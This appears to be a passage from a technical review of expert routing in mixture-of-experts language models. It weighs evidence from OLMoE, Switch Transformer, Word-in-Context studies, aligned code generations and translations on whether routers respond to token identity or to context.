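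Routing also seemed to settle early. Xue and colleagues compared checkpoints saved every 200 billion training tokens and found that "ed" and "an" still went to mostly the same experts, even though they had reduced the share of code in the training data and changed the training objective. They suggest that an expert gets better at a token the more it processes it, so sending the token elsewhere would raise the loss. They also proposed removing the learned router after the first phase of training, which would be a sensible way to save computation if routing depended on tokens alone.

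Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing also settles early in OLMoE. They ran the same text through saved versions of the model and counted how many of each token's 8 experts matched those of the final version. Up to about 60% matched after 1% of training, compared with 12.5% for random choice, and up to about 80% matched after 40% of training. Because each comparison uses the same token in the same text, a router that had learned to follow context would score just as high as one that had learned to follow tokens. Layer 0 settled much more slowly than the other layers, and later layers settled sooner, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that early routers only have to learn a list of tokens.

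Xue and colleagues' plots can also hide the effect of context because they show only totals. Suppose half of all occurrences of "ed" go to experts 30 and 31, and the other half go to experts 5 and 9, depending entirely on the preceding text. A plot of the totals would show "ed" using 4 of 32 experts, which looks like strong specialization by token even though context determines which pair is used. Concentration on a few experts shows that token identity limits the choice, but it doesn't rule out an effect of context within those limits.

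Two later papers challenge the claim on other grounds. Hayashi and colleagues object that it rests on a single layer and that nobody checked whether the same token kept its experts in different contexts. In their own data from Qwen3.5, how strongly token identity influences routing varies from layer to layer. In the OpenMoE paper, Xue and colleagues had shown the third expert layer because they saw no significant differences between layers. That layer is in the second half of the model, so the pattern can't be explained as an early-layer effect. If the other layers do look the same, OpenMoE is a counterexample to the common account of how routing changes with depth, but the paper's plots don't let readers check whether they do.

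Insufficient training, which Wang and colleagues believe causes the pattern, is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenMoE was indeed a weak model, answering about 26.2% of MMLU's four-option questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. But Xue and colleagues found the same concentration in DeepSeekMoE, a 16-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on about twice as many tokens as OpenMoE and that scored 45.5% on MMLU in Muennighoff and colleagues' tests. Mixtral did not show the concentration, possibly because its developers built it from an existing dense model.

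### The current token or the next one

OLMoE provides a test of whether late routers follow the token the model is about to produce. Muennighoff and colleagues computed vocabulary specialization, the share of a token's occurrences that go to one particular expert, for both input and output tokens. The input token is the one the layer is processing, and the output token is either the next one in the text or the one the model predicts. To compare layers, they counted only the top-scoring expert and averaged over the experts in each layer.

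Vocabulary specialization is higher in later layers, which specialize more on predicted tokens than on input tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues find this plausible because early layers contain less information about what the model will predict. Predictions depend on context, so routing can become easier to predict from the predicted token while depending less on the input token and more on context.

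The detailed examples come from layer 7, a middle layer. In the table below, 91% for "brother" means expert 3 was the top choice for 91% of the occurrences of "brother" in a sample of web text. For the predicted tokens, 35% for "mother" means expert 3 was the top choice at 35% of the positions where the model predicted "mother" next. Choosing experts at random would give 1.6%.

| Expert | Input tokens | Predicted next tokens |
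|---|---|---|
| 37 | "Sunday" 100%, "Christmas" 100% | "days" 91%, "month" 88% |
| 7 | "Jesus" 98%, "Holy" 80% | "glory" 72%, "Jesus" 69% |
| 3 | "brother" 91%, "daughter" 78% | "mother" 35%, "girl" 28% |
| 58 | opening bracket with quotation mark 100% | "see" 95%, "including" 88% |
| 23 | "Therefore" 55%, "So" 46%, "But" 38% | "Republican" 50%, "according" 39% |

Expert 3 seems to follow the current word, since its shares for family terms are much higher on the input side. Expert 58 is harder to interpret. It receives opening brackets, and "see" and "including" often follow them. The router may respond to the bracket, to the prediction or to both, and the percentages would look much the same in each case. The later layers raise the same problem, because the current token always restricts what can follow.

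The table also shows that how strongly a token's identity determines its routing can vary within a single layer. "Sunday" always has the same top expert, while expert 23 is the top expert for less than half of the occurrences of "So". An average for the whole layer hides this difference. Muennighoff and colleagues list the tokens with the highest shares for each expert, so the examples are not a fair sample of the vocabulary.

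### Topics in other models

Unlike Mixtral's, OLMoE's routing differs strongly between domains. One expert in layer 0 is among the 8 selected for nearly 100% of tokens from arXiv papers, compared with 12.5% if all experts were used equally, while general web text uses the experts much more evenly. Vocabulary alone does not easily explain this, because "the", "of" and commas are common in both papers and web pages, and a lookup table that sent them to one expert in papers would also do so on web pages. The first layer may therefore already respond to some feature of the preceding text, such as its formatting, though nobody has tested this by placing the same words in both settings.

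In layer 7, vocabulary explains more of the routing. Expert 4 handles measurement terms such as "GHz" and "sq", which are common in papers and code but rare in books. Expert 3 handles family terms and is among the three busiest experts for books. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that specialization by domain and by vocabulary are closely linked, because each domain has its own distribution of words.

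In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) recorded routing in DeepSeekMoE, which sends each token to 6 of 64 experts in addition to 2 shared ones. They compared English books, French questions and answers, and school mathematics problems. In each domain, a few experts received far more than 9.4% of tokens, the share each would get if routing were even, while most showed little preference. Chaudhari and colleagues report that very few experts account for over half of the routing decisions across domains. An expert is specialized in a domain only if it receives a larger share of tokens there than elsewhere, since an expert can exceed 9.4% in every domain. French also consists largely of tokens that seldom appear in English text, so a difference in routing between the French and English texts is weak evidence that routing depends on context.

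Chaudhari and colleagues also found that perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only about 5% when they used the top-scoring expert alone instead of all six. A change in the sixth-ranked expert may therefore make little difference to the model's predictions, even though the overlap measures count it in full. They also report cosine similarities of up to 0.95 between the layer's output with one expert and with six. These are less informative, because both outputs include the same hidden state from before the expert layer and would be similar even if the experts' contributions differed.

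*DBES* (2026), a benchmark of expert specialization, has the widest comparison of topics across layer depth. It measures how similarly different domains use the experts in the first, middle and last layers. In DeepSeek-R1, the similarity between domains starts above 0.9 and falls steadily through to the last layer. In Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model, most domains use similar experts in the first layer, different ones in the middle and similar ones again at the end. Medical text is an exception, with a similarity to the other domains of only about 0.2 from the first layer on. This early difference is hard to reconcile with another conclusion in *DBES*, that specialization is near zero in the shallow layers of every model.

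The contrast in the last layers does not seem to come from the measurement method, since *DBES* applies the same one to both models. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) reports late-layer specialization like DeepSeek-R1's in a small transformer whose eight layers alternate between dense and mixture-of-experts. Specialization was low in the first expert layer and highest in the last. But domains could separate in late layers because the routers follow context, because they follow predicted words that differ between domains, or because they divide the input vocabulary differently from the early routers. Similarity between whole domains cannot distinguish these explanations.

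### Grammar and position

Routing might depend on grammar, which falls between token identity and meaning. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, ran 5,000 English sentences through six models, including Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE. For each part of speech in each layer, they found the k experts that received the most tokens and computed the share of that part of speech's tokens that these experts handled. Averaged over layers and parts of speech, the share was 50.2% in Mixtral, where an even spread across experts would give 25%, and 48.8% in OLMoE, where it would give 12.5%.

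A single layer can be much more specialized than the average. Mixtral's share for determiners such as "the" and "this" averages 54.8% across layers and reaches 87.4% in the most specialized layer. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, the figures for punctuation are 64.2% and 84.5%. But these classes have very few members, so a table that assigned each determiner or punctuation mark to fixed experts would also give high shares. Nouns are a better test because there are so many of them. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the average share is 57.1% for punctuation but only 27.7% for nouns, compared with 6.7% if experts were used evenly.

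Antoine and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from its expert path. With all selected experts as input, accuracy ranged from 75% for OLMoE to 89% for Phi-3.5-MoE. By comparison, always guessing a word's most common part of speech was right 91% of the time. The paths contain a lot of grammatical information, but no more than the word alone would provide. The same words could also appear in both the training and test sets, so the network could have learned which paths belong to which words. A stricter test would check whether the path of a word such as "walk" changes between its uses as a noun and as a verb.

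In three of the six models tested (DeepSeekMoE, Phi-3.5-MoE and Databricks' DBRX), removing the first layers from the path reduced accuracy more than removing the last ones. This supports the view that early routing reveals more about the token itself, but it isn't direct evidence about context. Late routing could be a poor guide to grammar for other reasons, such as following the predicted next token.

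A router might also use a token's position. Bershatsky and Oseledets trained a linear classifier to predict each token's position in a 256-token sequence from the hidden states entering OLMoE's first router. The classifier identified the correct half of the sequence 91.7% of the time, the correct quarter 75.9% of the time, and the correct block of 16 tokens 41.8% of the time, where chance is 6.3%. It could not tell odd positions from even ones, scoring 49.9%. The researchers attribute this pattern to the slowly varying part of the signal through which attention encodes the distance between tokens. The number of preceding tokens that attention averages over might also reveal a token's rough position.

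The experiment confirms that the first router's input contains more than token identity. It does not show that the router uses this information, because the classifier could have used directions in the hidden state that may not affect routing. They also measured the rate at which tokens went to each of OLMoE's experts over the first 512 positions. The rates fluctuated around a steady average, which suggests that position has only a small effect on selection. In OpenMoE, Xue and colleagues did find that certain positions favoured some experts and that adjacent positions favoured similar ones, but these preferences were weaker than those of individual tokens.

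### Separating token from context

A recording of routing on ordinary text can show that context has some effect. A token's embedding is the same wherever it occurs, so if "So" has expert 23 as its top choice only 46% of the time, the preceding text or the token's position must account for almost all of the variation. The recording doesn't show which feature matters, because the occurrences of "So" that go to expert 23 may come from informal web pages, start a paragraph and precede a pronoun all at once.

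A router that followed only the topic could also be mistaken for one that followed only the token. It would send "protein" to the same experts almost every time, because the word rarely appears outside biology and nutrition. In a plot by token, its routing would look independent of context. This problem affects Xue and colleagues' examples, "ed" and "an", less because they occur in every kind of text, but it applies to many of the rarer words in lists of each expert's top tokens.

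A larger sample does not solve either problem, because words, topics, grammar and position are correlated in language itself. Researchers have to choose or construct texts in which these factors vary independently. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) uses annotated pairs of texts to do this and tests the presumption that routing is independent of context.

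## Experiments that put the same word in different contexts

Researchers can separate the effect of context from that of the token by keeping a word fixed and changing the text around it. The main studies of routing that do this use Word-in-Context, a dataset that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados introduced in *WiC* (2018) to test whether a model's word vectors reflect meaning. Each item has two short texts containing the same noun or verb, and a label for whether the word has the same sense in both. For example, "bed" has different senses in a sentence about trash on a river bed and one about a glass of water beside a bed, while "air" has the same sense in "air pollution" and "let in some air".

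A researcher runs two texts that contain the same word through a model, records how the word is routed in each, and measures how closely the two routings match. If the router worked like a lookup table, the routings would match fully for every pair of texts. So if they match more closely when the word has the same sense in both texts than when it has different senses, the router must be responding to the surrounding text.

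The labels come from dictionaries. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados took usage examples from WordNet, Wiktionary and VerbNet. They dropped pairs whose senses were very close, because WordNet makes fine distinctions and lists more than 40 senses of "run". People who judged a sample of the remaining pairs without a dictionary matched the labels 80% of the time. On a sample of the dropped pairs, they matched the labels 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

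Some items are poorly suited to routing experiments. A few pairs use different forms of a word, such as "justify" and "justifies", so the token may change along with the context. In other items, such as "Air pollution", the target word comes first, so a left-to-right model has no context when it processes the word.

### Switch Transformers and human judgements

*Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, by Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas, examines the Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model from Google. Word order matters less in its encoder, which reads the whole input in both directions. A decoder then generates text one token at a time. Each half has six expert layers, which alternate with ordinary ones, and the router picks a single expert per token. The model comes in versions with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 experts per layer. It learned by filling in masked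 stretches of text, while the models in the earlier sections learned by predicting the next token.

Arnold and colleagues compared full lists of routing probabilities instead of selected experts. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon similarity, is highest when two lists are identical. It detects changes that leave the top expert in place, but it can miss a switch from one top expert to another. If two experts' probabilities move from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the token goes to a different expert although the lists are almost the same.

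The first test, on single words, was whether routing was more similar for words that people consider more alike. Averaged over the five encoders, routing similarity had a rank correlation of 0.308 with ratings of how strongly two words are associated and 0.188 with ratings of strict similarity in meaning. The decoder's correlations were lower, at 0.139 and 0.118.

To add context, they used the Stanford Contextual Word Similarity dataset (SCWS), which contains 2,003 pairs of words with a passage for each word. Ten people rated the similarity of each pair. The table gives the correlation between these ratings and routing similarity, with and without the passages.

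| Experts per layer | Encoder, no context | Encoder, context | Gain | Decoder, no context | Decoder, context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.244 | 0.318 | 0.074 | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.349 | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.198 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| 32 | 0.387 | 0.463 | 0.076 | 0.300 | 0.152 | −0.148 |
| 64 | 0.256 | 0.398 | 0.142 | 0.283 | 0.376 | 0.093 |
| 128 | 0.150 | 0.308 | 0.158 | 0.138 | 0.256 | 0.118 |
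| Average | 0.277 | 0.379 | 0.101 | 0.214 | 0.230 | 0.016 |

Context raised the correlation in every encoder. The decoder average barely changed, and Arnold and colleagues conclude that decoder routing is much less sensitive to context. That average depends heavily on the version with 32 experts, where context halved the correlation. Across the other four decoders, the average correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.249. With 64 or 128 experts, context raised the decoder's correlation by more than it raised the encoder's with 8, 16 or 32.

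The gains are largest at 64 and 128 experts in both halves, and Arnold and colleagues infer that context-sensitivity increases with the number of experts. The larger gains may partly come from a low starting point. The encoder with 128 experts gained the most, but it has the lowest correlation of the five both with and without context. Some of the gain may also come from giving the router normal input, since the model learned from running text, not single words.

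SCWS is a poor test of whether routing uses context. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados found that one person's ratings correlate at only 0.52 on average with the mean of the others. Word vectors that ignore context reach 0.65, because 92% of the pairs consist of two different words. A correlation of 0.379 is therefore no evidence that routing uses context, though the gain from adding context is some evidence that it does.

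Word-in-Context avoids this problem because both sentences in a pair contain the same word. Arnold and colleagues found more similar routing in same-sense pairs than in different-sense pairs, but both groups included many pairs with very similar routing and many with very different routing.

Arnold and colleagues compared layers using Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. It rises through the encoder's early layers, peaks in the middle ones and then declines slightly, but it stays low and fairly flat throughout the decoder. They suggest that the late routers specialize in reconstructing the masked text. The curve for each half of the model has only six points and pools all five versions of the model, so it cannot show whether the peak moves with the number of experts.

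They also checked whether words with more dictionary senses showed a larger difference in routing, and found no significant relationship.

### Six decoder-only models

Most current language models have no encoder and process text only from left to right. Olson and colleagues ran the Word-in-Context test on six of them: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Mixtral-8x7B, Mixtral-8x22B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. For each of about 1,000 sentence pairs, they counted the experts that the two uses of the word shared at each layer.

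When the target word comes first in a sentence, attention at that word cannot draw on the context that follows. The prompt therefore repeats the word after the sentence, where attention can draw on all of it. It asks the model to define the word in its context, then supplies the opening of the answer, "Sure! Here is the definition of the word", followed by the word itself. For reasoning models, it supplies the opening of a train of thought about the word's meaning.

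A drawback of this solution is that the words just before the last copy are the same in every prompt, which probably raises the overlap for both kinds of pair. The model is also about to write a definition, which depends more on the word's sense than most continuations do, so the gap between the two kinds of pair may be smaller in ordinary text.

In all six models, same-sense pairs shared more experts than different-sense pairs, with p below 0.001 when averaged over layers. The gap is widest in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1, and smaller in the early and late layers. One sentence in the paper states the test's logic backwards, treating more overlap for different senses as the evidence, but the results and conclusions follow the correct logic.

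The gap is also small, averaging at most about 0.06 in any model on the chance-corrected scale, where identical selections score 1. In DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 experts per token, this is less than half an expert. An effect this small can still produce a low p-value. If the 1,000 pairs were split evenly, a gap of 0.03 would reach p = 0.001 as long as the standard deviation between pairs was below about 0.14.

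Olson and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the assumption that routing is primarily token-based. The results rule out routing that depends only on the token, but they are weaker evidence against routing that depends primarily on it. The companion test, which replaces "glorious" with "splendid" or "notable", uses SWORDS, a dataset of word substitutions that people have rated for meaning. In all six models, the substitute closer in meaning shared more experts with the original word (p < 0.0001).

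Together, the two tests suggest that routing in the Mixtral models depends heavily on the token itself in part of the network. The average overlap stays above about 0.6 at every layer when the same word appears in different sentences, but drops below 0.3 in at least some layers when only the word changes. The comparison is rough because the prompts also differ in other ways.

The Llama 4 curves are much noisier than the others. These models select one routed expert per token, so each pair of tokens either agrees completely or not at all. If about 70% of pairs agreed and each group had 500 pairs, the gap at a single layer would have a standard error of about 0.03, as large as many of the gaps the test is meant to detect. Averaging over layers reduces this noise, but the layer-by-layer shape of the Llama 4 curves is still hard to trust.

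Overlap in the Llama 4 models also spikes in the second-to-last layer, which Olson and colleagues note but do not explain. The prompt is one possible cause. After "the definition of the word bank", the next token is likely to be a colon or another standard continuation, whichever sense of "bank" the sentence used. If routing in late layers depends on the predicted token, the router would choose the same expert for both senses.

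Olson and colleagues add a case study of DeepSeek-R1 working through a simulated science problem. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state with a few active features out of many, on the inputs to the layer-7 router. Tokens that activated the same feature tended to have the same most frequent experts. For example, "hypothesis", "definitely" and "perform" had the same top five. The researchers interpret this as specialization by pattern of thought. But they found the features in the router's own input, so the result may only confirm that the router gives similar scores to similar hidden states.

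The case study also contains a hint in the other direction, since "Wait" and "wait" share only one of their five most frequent experts. But capitalization changes the token and also tends to go with a different use of the word, so the example doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each. Olson and colleagues chose layer 7 as a compromise between early layers, where they saw a clear mapping from tokens to experts, and later layers, where expert selection was more diverse.

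### Sensitivity to sense and sensitivity to context

Every Word-in-Context pair contains two different texts, so the context changes even when the word's sense stays the same. The gap between same-sense and different-sense pairs therefore shows only how much more the routing changes when the sense changes too. The results are often read more broadly, as a measure of how much routing depends on context. Arnold and colleagues obscure the change of context when they call the same-sense pairs "identical contexts".

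Three invented routers illustrate the difference:

| What the router follows | Overlap, same sense | Overlap, different senses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Token and its sense | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Token and its grammatical role | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last router is sensitive to context because it sends "bank" to different experts when the word is the subject of a sentence and when it is the object. But if roles vary as much in same-sense pairs as in different-sense pairs, the test gives this router a gap of zero, the same as a lookup table. A gap of zero therefore does not rule out forms of context-sensitivity other than sensitivity to sense. Measuring context-sensitivity in the strict sense requires both the gap and how far each overlap falls below 1.

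Research on hidden states gives good reason to expect the two quantities to differ greatly. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) compares the vectors of the same word in many contexts, in three early language models (BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo). The variety of contexts a word appears in explains how much its vectors vary better than its number of meanings does. Stopwords (very common words such as "the") have some of the most variable vectors, although they are hardly ambiguous. *Lost in Context?* (2022) reports that even when a word keeps its sense, its vectors differ between contexts, by an amount that depends on the layer and the model. If routers respond to these differences, "the" could change experts from sentence to sentence, and Word-in-Context would miss it because it tests only nouns and verbs. This would also help explain the lack of a clear link between routing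 and the number of senses in the Switch Transformer.

The overlaps that Olson and colleagues recorded also suggest that the DeepSeek models may be considerably more sensitive to context than the gap indicates. The overlaps fall to about 0.4 in some layers, but the average gap is at most about 0.06, so much of the change in experts probably occurs in same-sense pairs too.

The gap may not come from sense alone, because texts that use a word in the same sense are more likely to concern the same topic. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tested a method that averages the vectors of all the words in each text, regardless of order, and labels the senses as the same if the two averages are close. It was right on 58.7% of 1,400 test items, clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. A router could likewise produce a gap by responding to the topic of the text, without distinguishing between senses of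 a word.

A stricter experiment would vary topic and sense independently. "Beside the flooded river stood the offices of the bank" uses the financial sense in a text about a river, while "The investors had lunch on the grassy bank" uses the river sense in a text about investors. If routing depended on sense, the first "bank" would share more experts with "bank" in ordinary financial news than the second would. If it depended on topic, the second could share more. Neither Arnold and colleagues nor Olson and colleagues include such a test.

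Errors in the labels, by contrast, make the gap look too small. If 20% of the pairs in each group belonged in the other, a true gap of 0.10 would appear as 0.06. The 80% agreement between people and labels shows that many cases are doubtful, but not that a fifth of the labels are wrong, since people make mistakes too.

The boundaries between word senses are partly a matter of choice. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including an instruction-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, to judge whether pairs of this kind used a word in the same sense. One pair used "club" for a social or sporting club and for a body that makes administrative decisions. The pair is labelled as sharing one sense, an organized group, but a model may reasonably separate the two uses. On a dataset with coarse senses, where half of the pairs were labelled as different, the models answered "different"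 between 61% and 69% of the time, depending on the prompt. On a second dataset with finer senses, human reviewers looked at 140 of the model answers that had been marked wrong and agreed with the model on 76.

These are the models' answers, and a router may not draw the same distinctions. But if Mixtral's routers also separate uses that a dictionary groups together, some same-sense pairs will have low overlap because their meanings differ. Coarse sense labels can therefore shrink the gap in overlap between same-sense and different-sense pairs, while topic can inflate it. The size of both effects is unknown for routing.

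### "Apple" and "bank"

The more direct approach is to measure how much a token's experts change between two contexts, without considering word senses. Wang and colleagues did this for "apple" in gpt-oss-20b and found that the experts used in everyday text and in code overlapped heavily in the first layer but less in later ones. The researchers repeated the comparison with a six-token phrase in an everyday and a medical context, and describe the same dependence on context in the deeper layers.

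The theory predicts this pattern, and Wang and colleagues present it as evidence against the context-independent specialization that Xue and colleagues reported in OpenMoE. But the evidence is one word and one phrase in one model, which they show as a diagram of the experts without overlap scores. "Apple" in code is also likely to be a company or a variable name, so its sense probably changes along with its context. For the phrase, Wang and colleagues counted how often each expert was active over all six tokens. This method can miss some changes, because the totals would stay the same if two tokens swapped experts between contexts.

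It is also hard to tell how far the decline continues into the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, where the routers use few experts when processing a prompt. Wang and colleagues kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in the last two layers, and prediction error on prompts about four topics rose by less than 10%. A token could still move between those 12 experts as its context changed. But two random selections of 4 experts from 12 share 1.33 on average, compared with 0.5 from 32, so chance alone would produce more overlap for "apple" in those layers.

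In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) fed the word "bank" to a small model of their own in two phrases, "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The model has 8 layers and about 80 million parameters, and was trained on Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 1,024 tiny experts, and the router selects 4 of them by comparing directions in a 64-dimensional space. This selection happens three times in a row within each layer, and the model updates the token's state after each one.

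Of the 4 experts chosen for each phrase at each selection, the two phrases had one in common at the first selection, one at the second and two at the third (Jaccard similarities of 14.3%, 14.3% and 33.3%). The three selections are steps inside a layer, so these figures do not show how routing changes from one layer to the next.

Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the routing is semantic. One pair of phrases cannot establish this, because the router could be responding to the previous word, "river" or "central". The low percentages also exaggerate the difference. Two random selections of 4 from 1,024 experts would share an expert less than 2% of the time, so even one shared expert suggests that the token still has some influence on routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak report that the few shared experts mostly handle function words such as determiners.

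Both examples show that context can change a token's experts. The researchers chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens across a vocabulary. Ye and colleagues made a larger comparison of a single token, the colon, and found that it takes different expert paths in Qwen3 depending on its function.

### A peak in the middle layers

According to the common account, routing depends more on context as depth increases. A gap that peaks in the middle layers and then shrinks differs from this pattern but does not contradict the account, because the gap can shrink for opposite reasons.

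Suppose that in a middle layer, same-sense pairs have an overlap of 0.70 and different-sense pairs 0.60. If the overlaps in a late layer are 0.85 and 0.82, routing depends less on the surrounding text there than in the middle layer. If they are 0.45 and 0.42, routing depends more on the text, but on features other than the word's sense, such as the likely next word. The gap falls from 0.10 to 0.03 in both cases, so only the overlaps themselves distinguish them. Researchers who use Word-in-Context usually base their conclusions on the gap.

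Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through three dense models, GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. Here too, the hidden states for different meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers, and they became partly similar again in the late ones. The next-token predictions, however, differed most in the final layers. Scott and colleagues transplanted hidden states from one run into another and confirmed that the remaining late differences determine the output.

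A router in a late layer could send both meanings of a word to the same experts if it responded to the parts of the hidden state that become similar again, or to different experts if it responded to the small differences that determine the prediction. Overall similarity between hidden states does not show which happens, because a router responds to only a few directions.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear classifiers that identify the input token from its hidden state. They perform best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recover before getting worse again near the end. If routers had access to the same information, the token's influence on routing could be weakest in the middle layers and return later, which would fit the peak that Olson and colleagues found.

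The position of the peak also varies. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a Word-in-Context study of the dense model Llama-2 in which information about word meaning peaked at layers 6 to 8 of 32. But *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* finds that the vectors of the same word in different contexts keep growing less alike towards the upper layers. The findings are compatible because the second covers any change in context, not only changes in the word's meaning. Routing could likewise be most sensitive to word meaning in the middle layers and to context in general in the last layers.

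## Comparisons of aligned code and of translated sentences

The theory's second prediction is that different tokens in the same context share more experts as depth increases, which the Word-in-Context experiments do not test. To test both predictions together, researchers have aligned longer texts. Some compared programs that a model wrote from the same prompt, where aligned positions may hold the same token or different ones. Others compared sentences with their translations, which keep the meaning but replace most of the tokens.

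### Programs written from one prompt

Hayashi and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for a C function that sorts a million integers, about 80% of them already in order. Where several next tokens were plausible, they let the model continue separately from each one. After 30 minutes they had 851 finished programs, which shared a prompt and often began the same way.

To find out which programs were the same, the researchers compiled them with optimization switched off and grouped those that produced identical assembly code. Of the 851 programs, 691 compiled, and they fell into 189 groups, the two largest with 219 and 201 members. Within a group, 99.6% of the differences were comments and blank lines. The model wrote comments even though the prompt forbade them, and one program had 112 lines of comments and 47 lines of code. The researchers had suppressed the model's usual reasoning before its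 answer, and they think this reasoning ended up in the comments.

A text-matching algorithm then lined up pairs of programs token by token. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity of the selected experts, which would be 0.016 if experts were chosen at random. "Equivalent" programs are those in the same group.

| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, equivalent programs | Different tokens, different programs |
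|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.495 | 0.177 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.597 | 0.437 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
| 26 | 0.575 | 0.433 | 0.194 | 0.188 |
| 34 | 0.666 | 0.483 | 0.116 | 0.156 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 0.118 |
| All 40 layers | 0.649 | 0.483 | 0.179 | 0.175 |

For the same token in different programs, the similarity falls from 0.709 in layer 0 to 0.485 in layer 14 and 0.401 in layer 38. The two occurrences share roughly 6.6 of 8 experts in layer 0, 5.2 in layer 14 and 4.6 in layer 38, a decline that the theory predicts. For different tokens in equivalent programs, the number of shared experts rises from about 1.3 in layer 0 to 2.9 in layer 14, also as predicted, but then varies without a clear trend.

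Hayashi and colleagues call this a crossing pattern, though the curves approach each other without crossing. The gap between the two columns for different programs is smallest in layer 20, where the same token still scores 0.437 and different tokens score 0.194. Token identity is therefore the stronger influence at every layer, at least within this narrow range of contexts. Context also affects routing, which the researchers count as evidence against OpenMoE's claim that routing is context-independent.

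The table gives mixed evidence that token identity regains influence in the late layers. In equivalent programs, the similarity for the same token drops to 0.575 in layer 26 and is higher again in layers 34 and 38, which the researchers describe as a partial recovery. In different programs, it rises briefly in layer 34 and then falls to its lowest value in the table. Because the token is the same in the two cases and only the similarity of the programs changes, the difference between them measures the effect of context. This difference grows from 0.12 in layer 0 to 0.22 in layer 38, where it is largest. By this measure, context has its strongest effect near the end of the model rather than in the middle.

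The alignment probably exaggerates the influence of the token. The matching algorithm looks for runs of tokens that two texts share, so two aligned occurrences of a token usually follow the same few tokens as well. A second measurement avoids this by comparing 20 pairs of programs step by step from the point where they split, without alignment. Where both programs had the same token at the same step, the similarity was 0.578 just after the split and 0.294 after 200 steps, or about 5.9 and 3.6 experts in common. A token therefore loses many of its shared experts as the texts diverge. Some of this drop may come from a change in the kind of token that matches, since only 2% of the distant positions have matching tokens.

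The middle-layer peak for different tokens is harder to interpret. Average agreement is almost the same for equivalent programs (0.179) as for different ones (0.175). It should be higher for equivalent programs if tokens shared experts because of what the program was doing at that point. The agreement seems to come from what all 851 texts have in common, such as the prompt, the task and the programming language. In layer 14, one expert that the router selects very often also raises the agreement. A comparison with unrelated text would show how much of the peak is specific to this context.

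Numbers have the lowest routing similarity of any token type, both when the two tokens match (0.522 in equivalent programs) and when they differ (0.095). Hayashi and colleagues conclude that the routing of numbers depends least on context. The result for matching tokens suggests the opposite, because the same number changes experts more often than the same keyword does (similarity 0.685).

Routing after the 30 layers with linear attention did not differ detectably from routing after the 10 with full attention (p = 0.84 for the same token and 0.89 for different tokens). This is not surprising, since every router's input includes the output of all earlier attention layers. The study covers one model and one programming task, and the alignment matched only about 26% of the text. The balance between the influence of token and context could be different in prose, where contexts vary more than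 they do among 851 attempts at one function.

### Sentences and their translations

Translating a text changes its surface form much more than editing a program does. If routers choose experts by meaning, a sentence and its translation should use similar experts. This comparison tests whether different tokens with similar meanings share experts, which is not context-sensitivity in the strict sense. Because tokens do not line up one to one across languages, researchers average the routing over a whole sentence or language.

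Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared how models route English sentences and their translations into 12 languages, using the translation dataset FLORES-200. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, Phi-3.5-MoE and OLMoE. At each layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over each sentence's tokens, then computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the English sentence's average and its translation's. The divergence is 0 when the two averages are identical.

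This divergence also depends on how concentrated the routing is. Suppose that a layer has four experts, and that an English sentence gives them average weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 while its translation gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.28 bits. If the weights were 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 against 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, it would be 1 bit, although the two sentences prefer opposite experts in both cases. Routing becomes more concentrated with depth, so the raw divergence would tend to rise for that reason alone. The researchers therefore divide it by

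F = log E − (H₁ + H₂)/2

where E is the number of experts and H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two averages. In the example, F is 0.28 in the first case and 1 in the second, so both score 1. With many experts the correction can go too far. Two sentences that each spread evenly over 16 of 128 experts, with none in common, would score only 0.33. This error lowers the scores of layers with concentrated routing, so it cannot explain why divergence rises in late layers.

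In Qwen3, routing for all 12 languages diverges from English strongly in the first layers, less in the middle and strongly again at the end. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in the same model, using a different dataset and counts of selected experts instead of probabilities. The pattern is flatter for related languages, whose routing is also more similar in the early and late layers.

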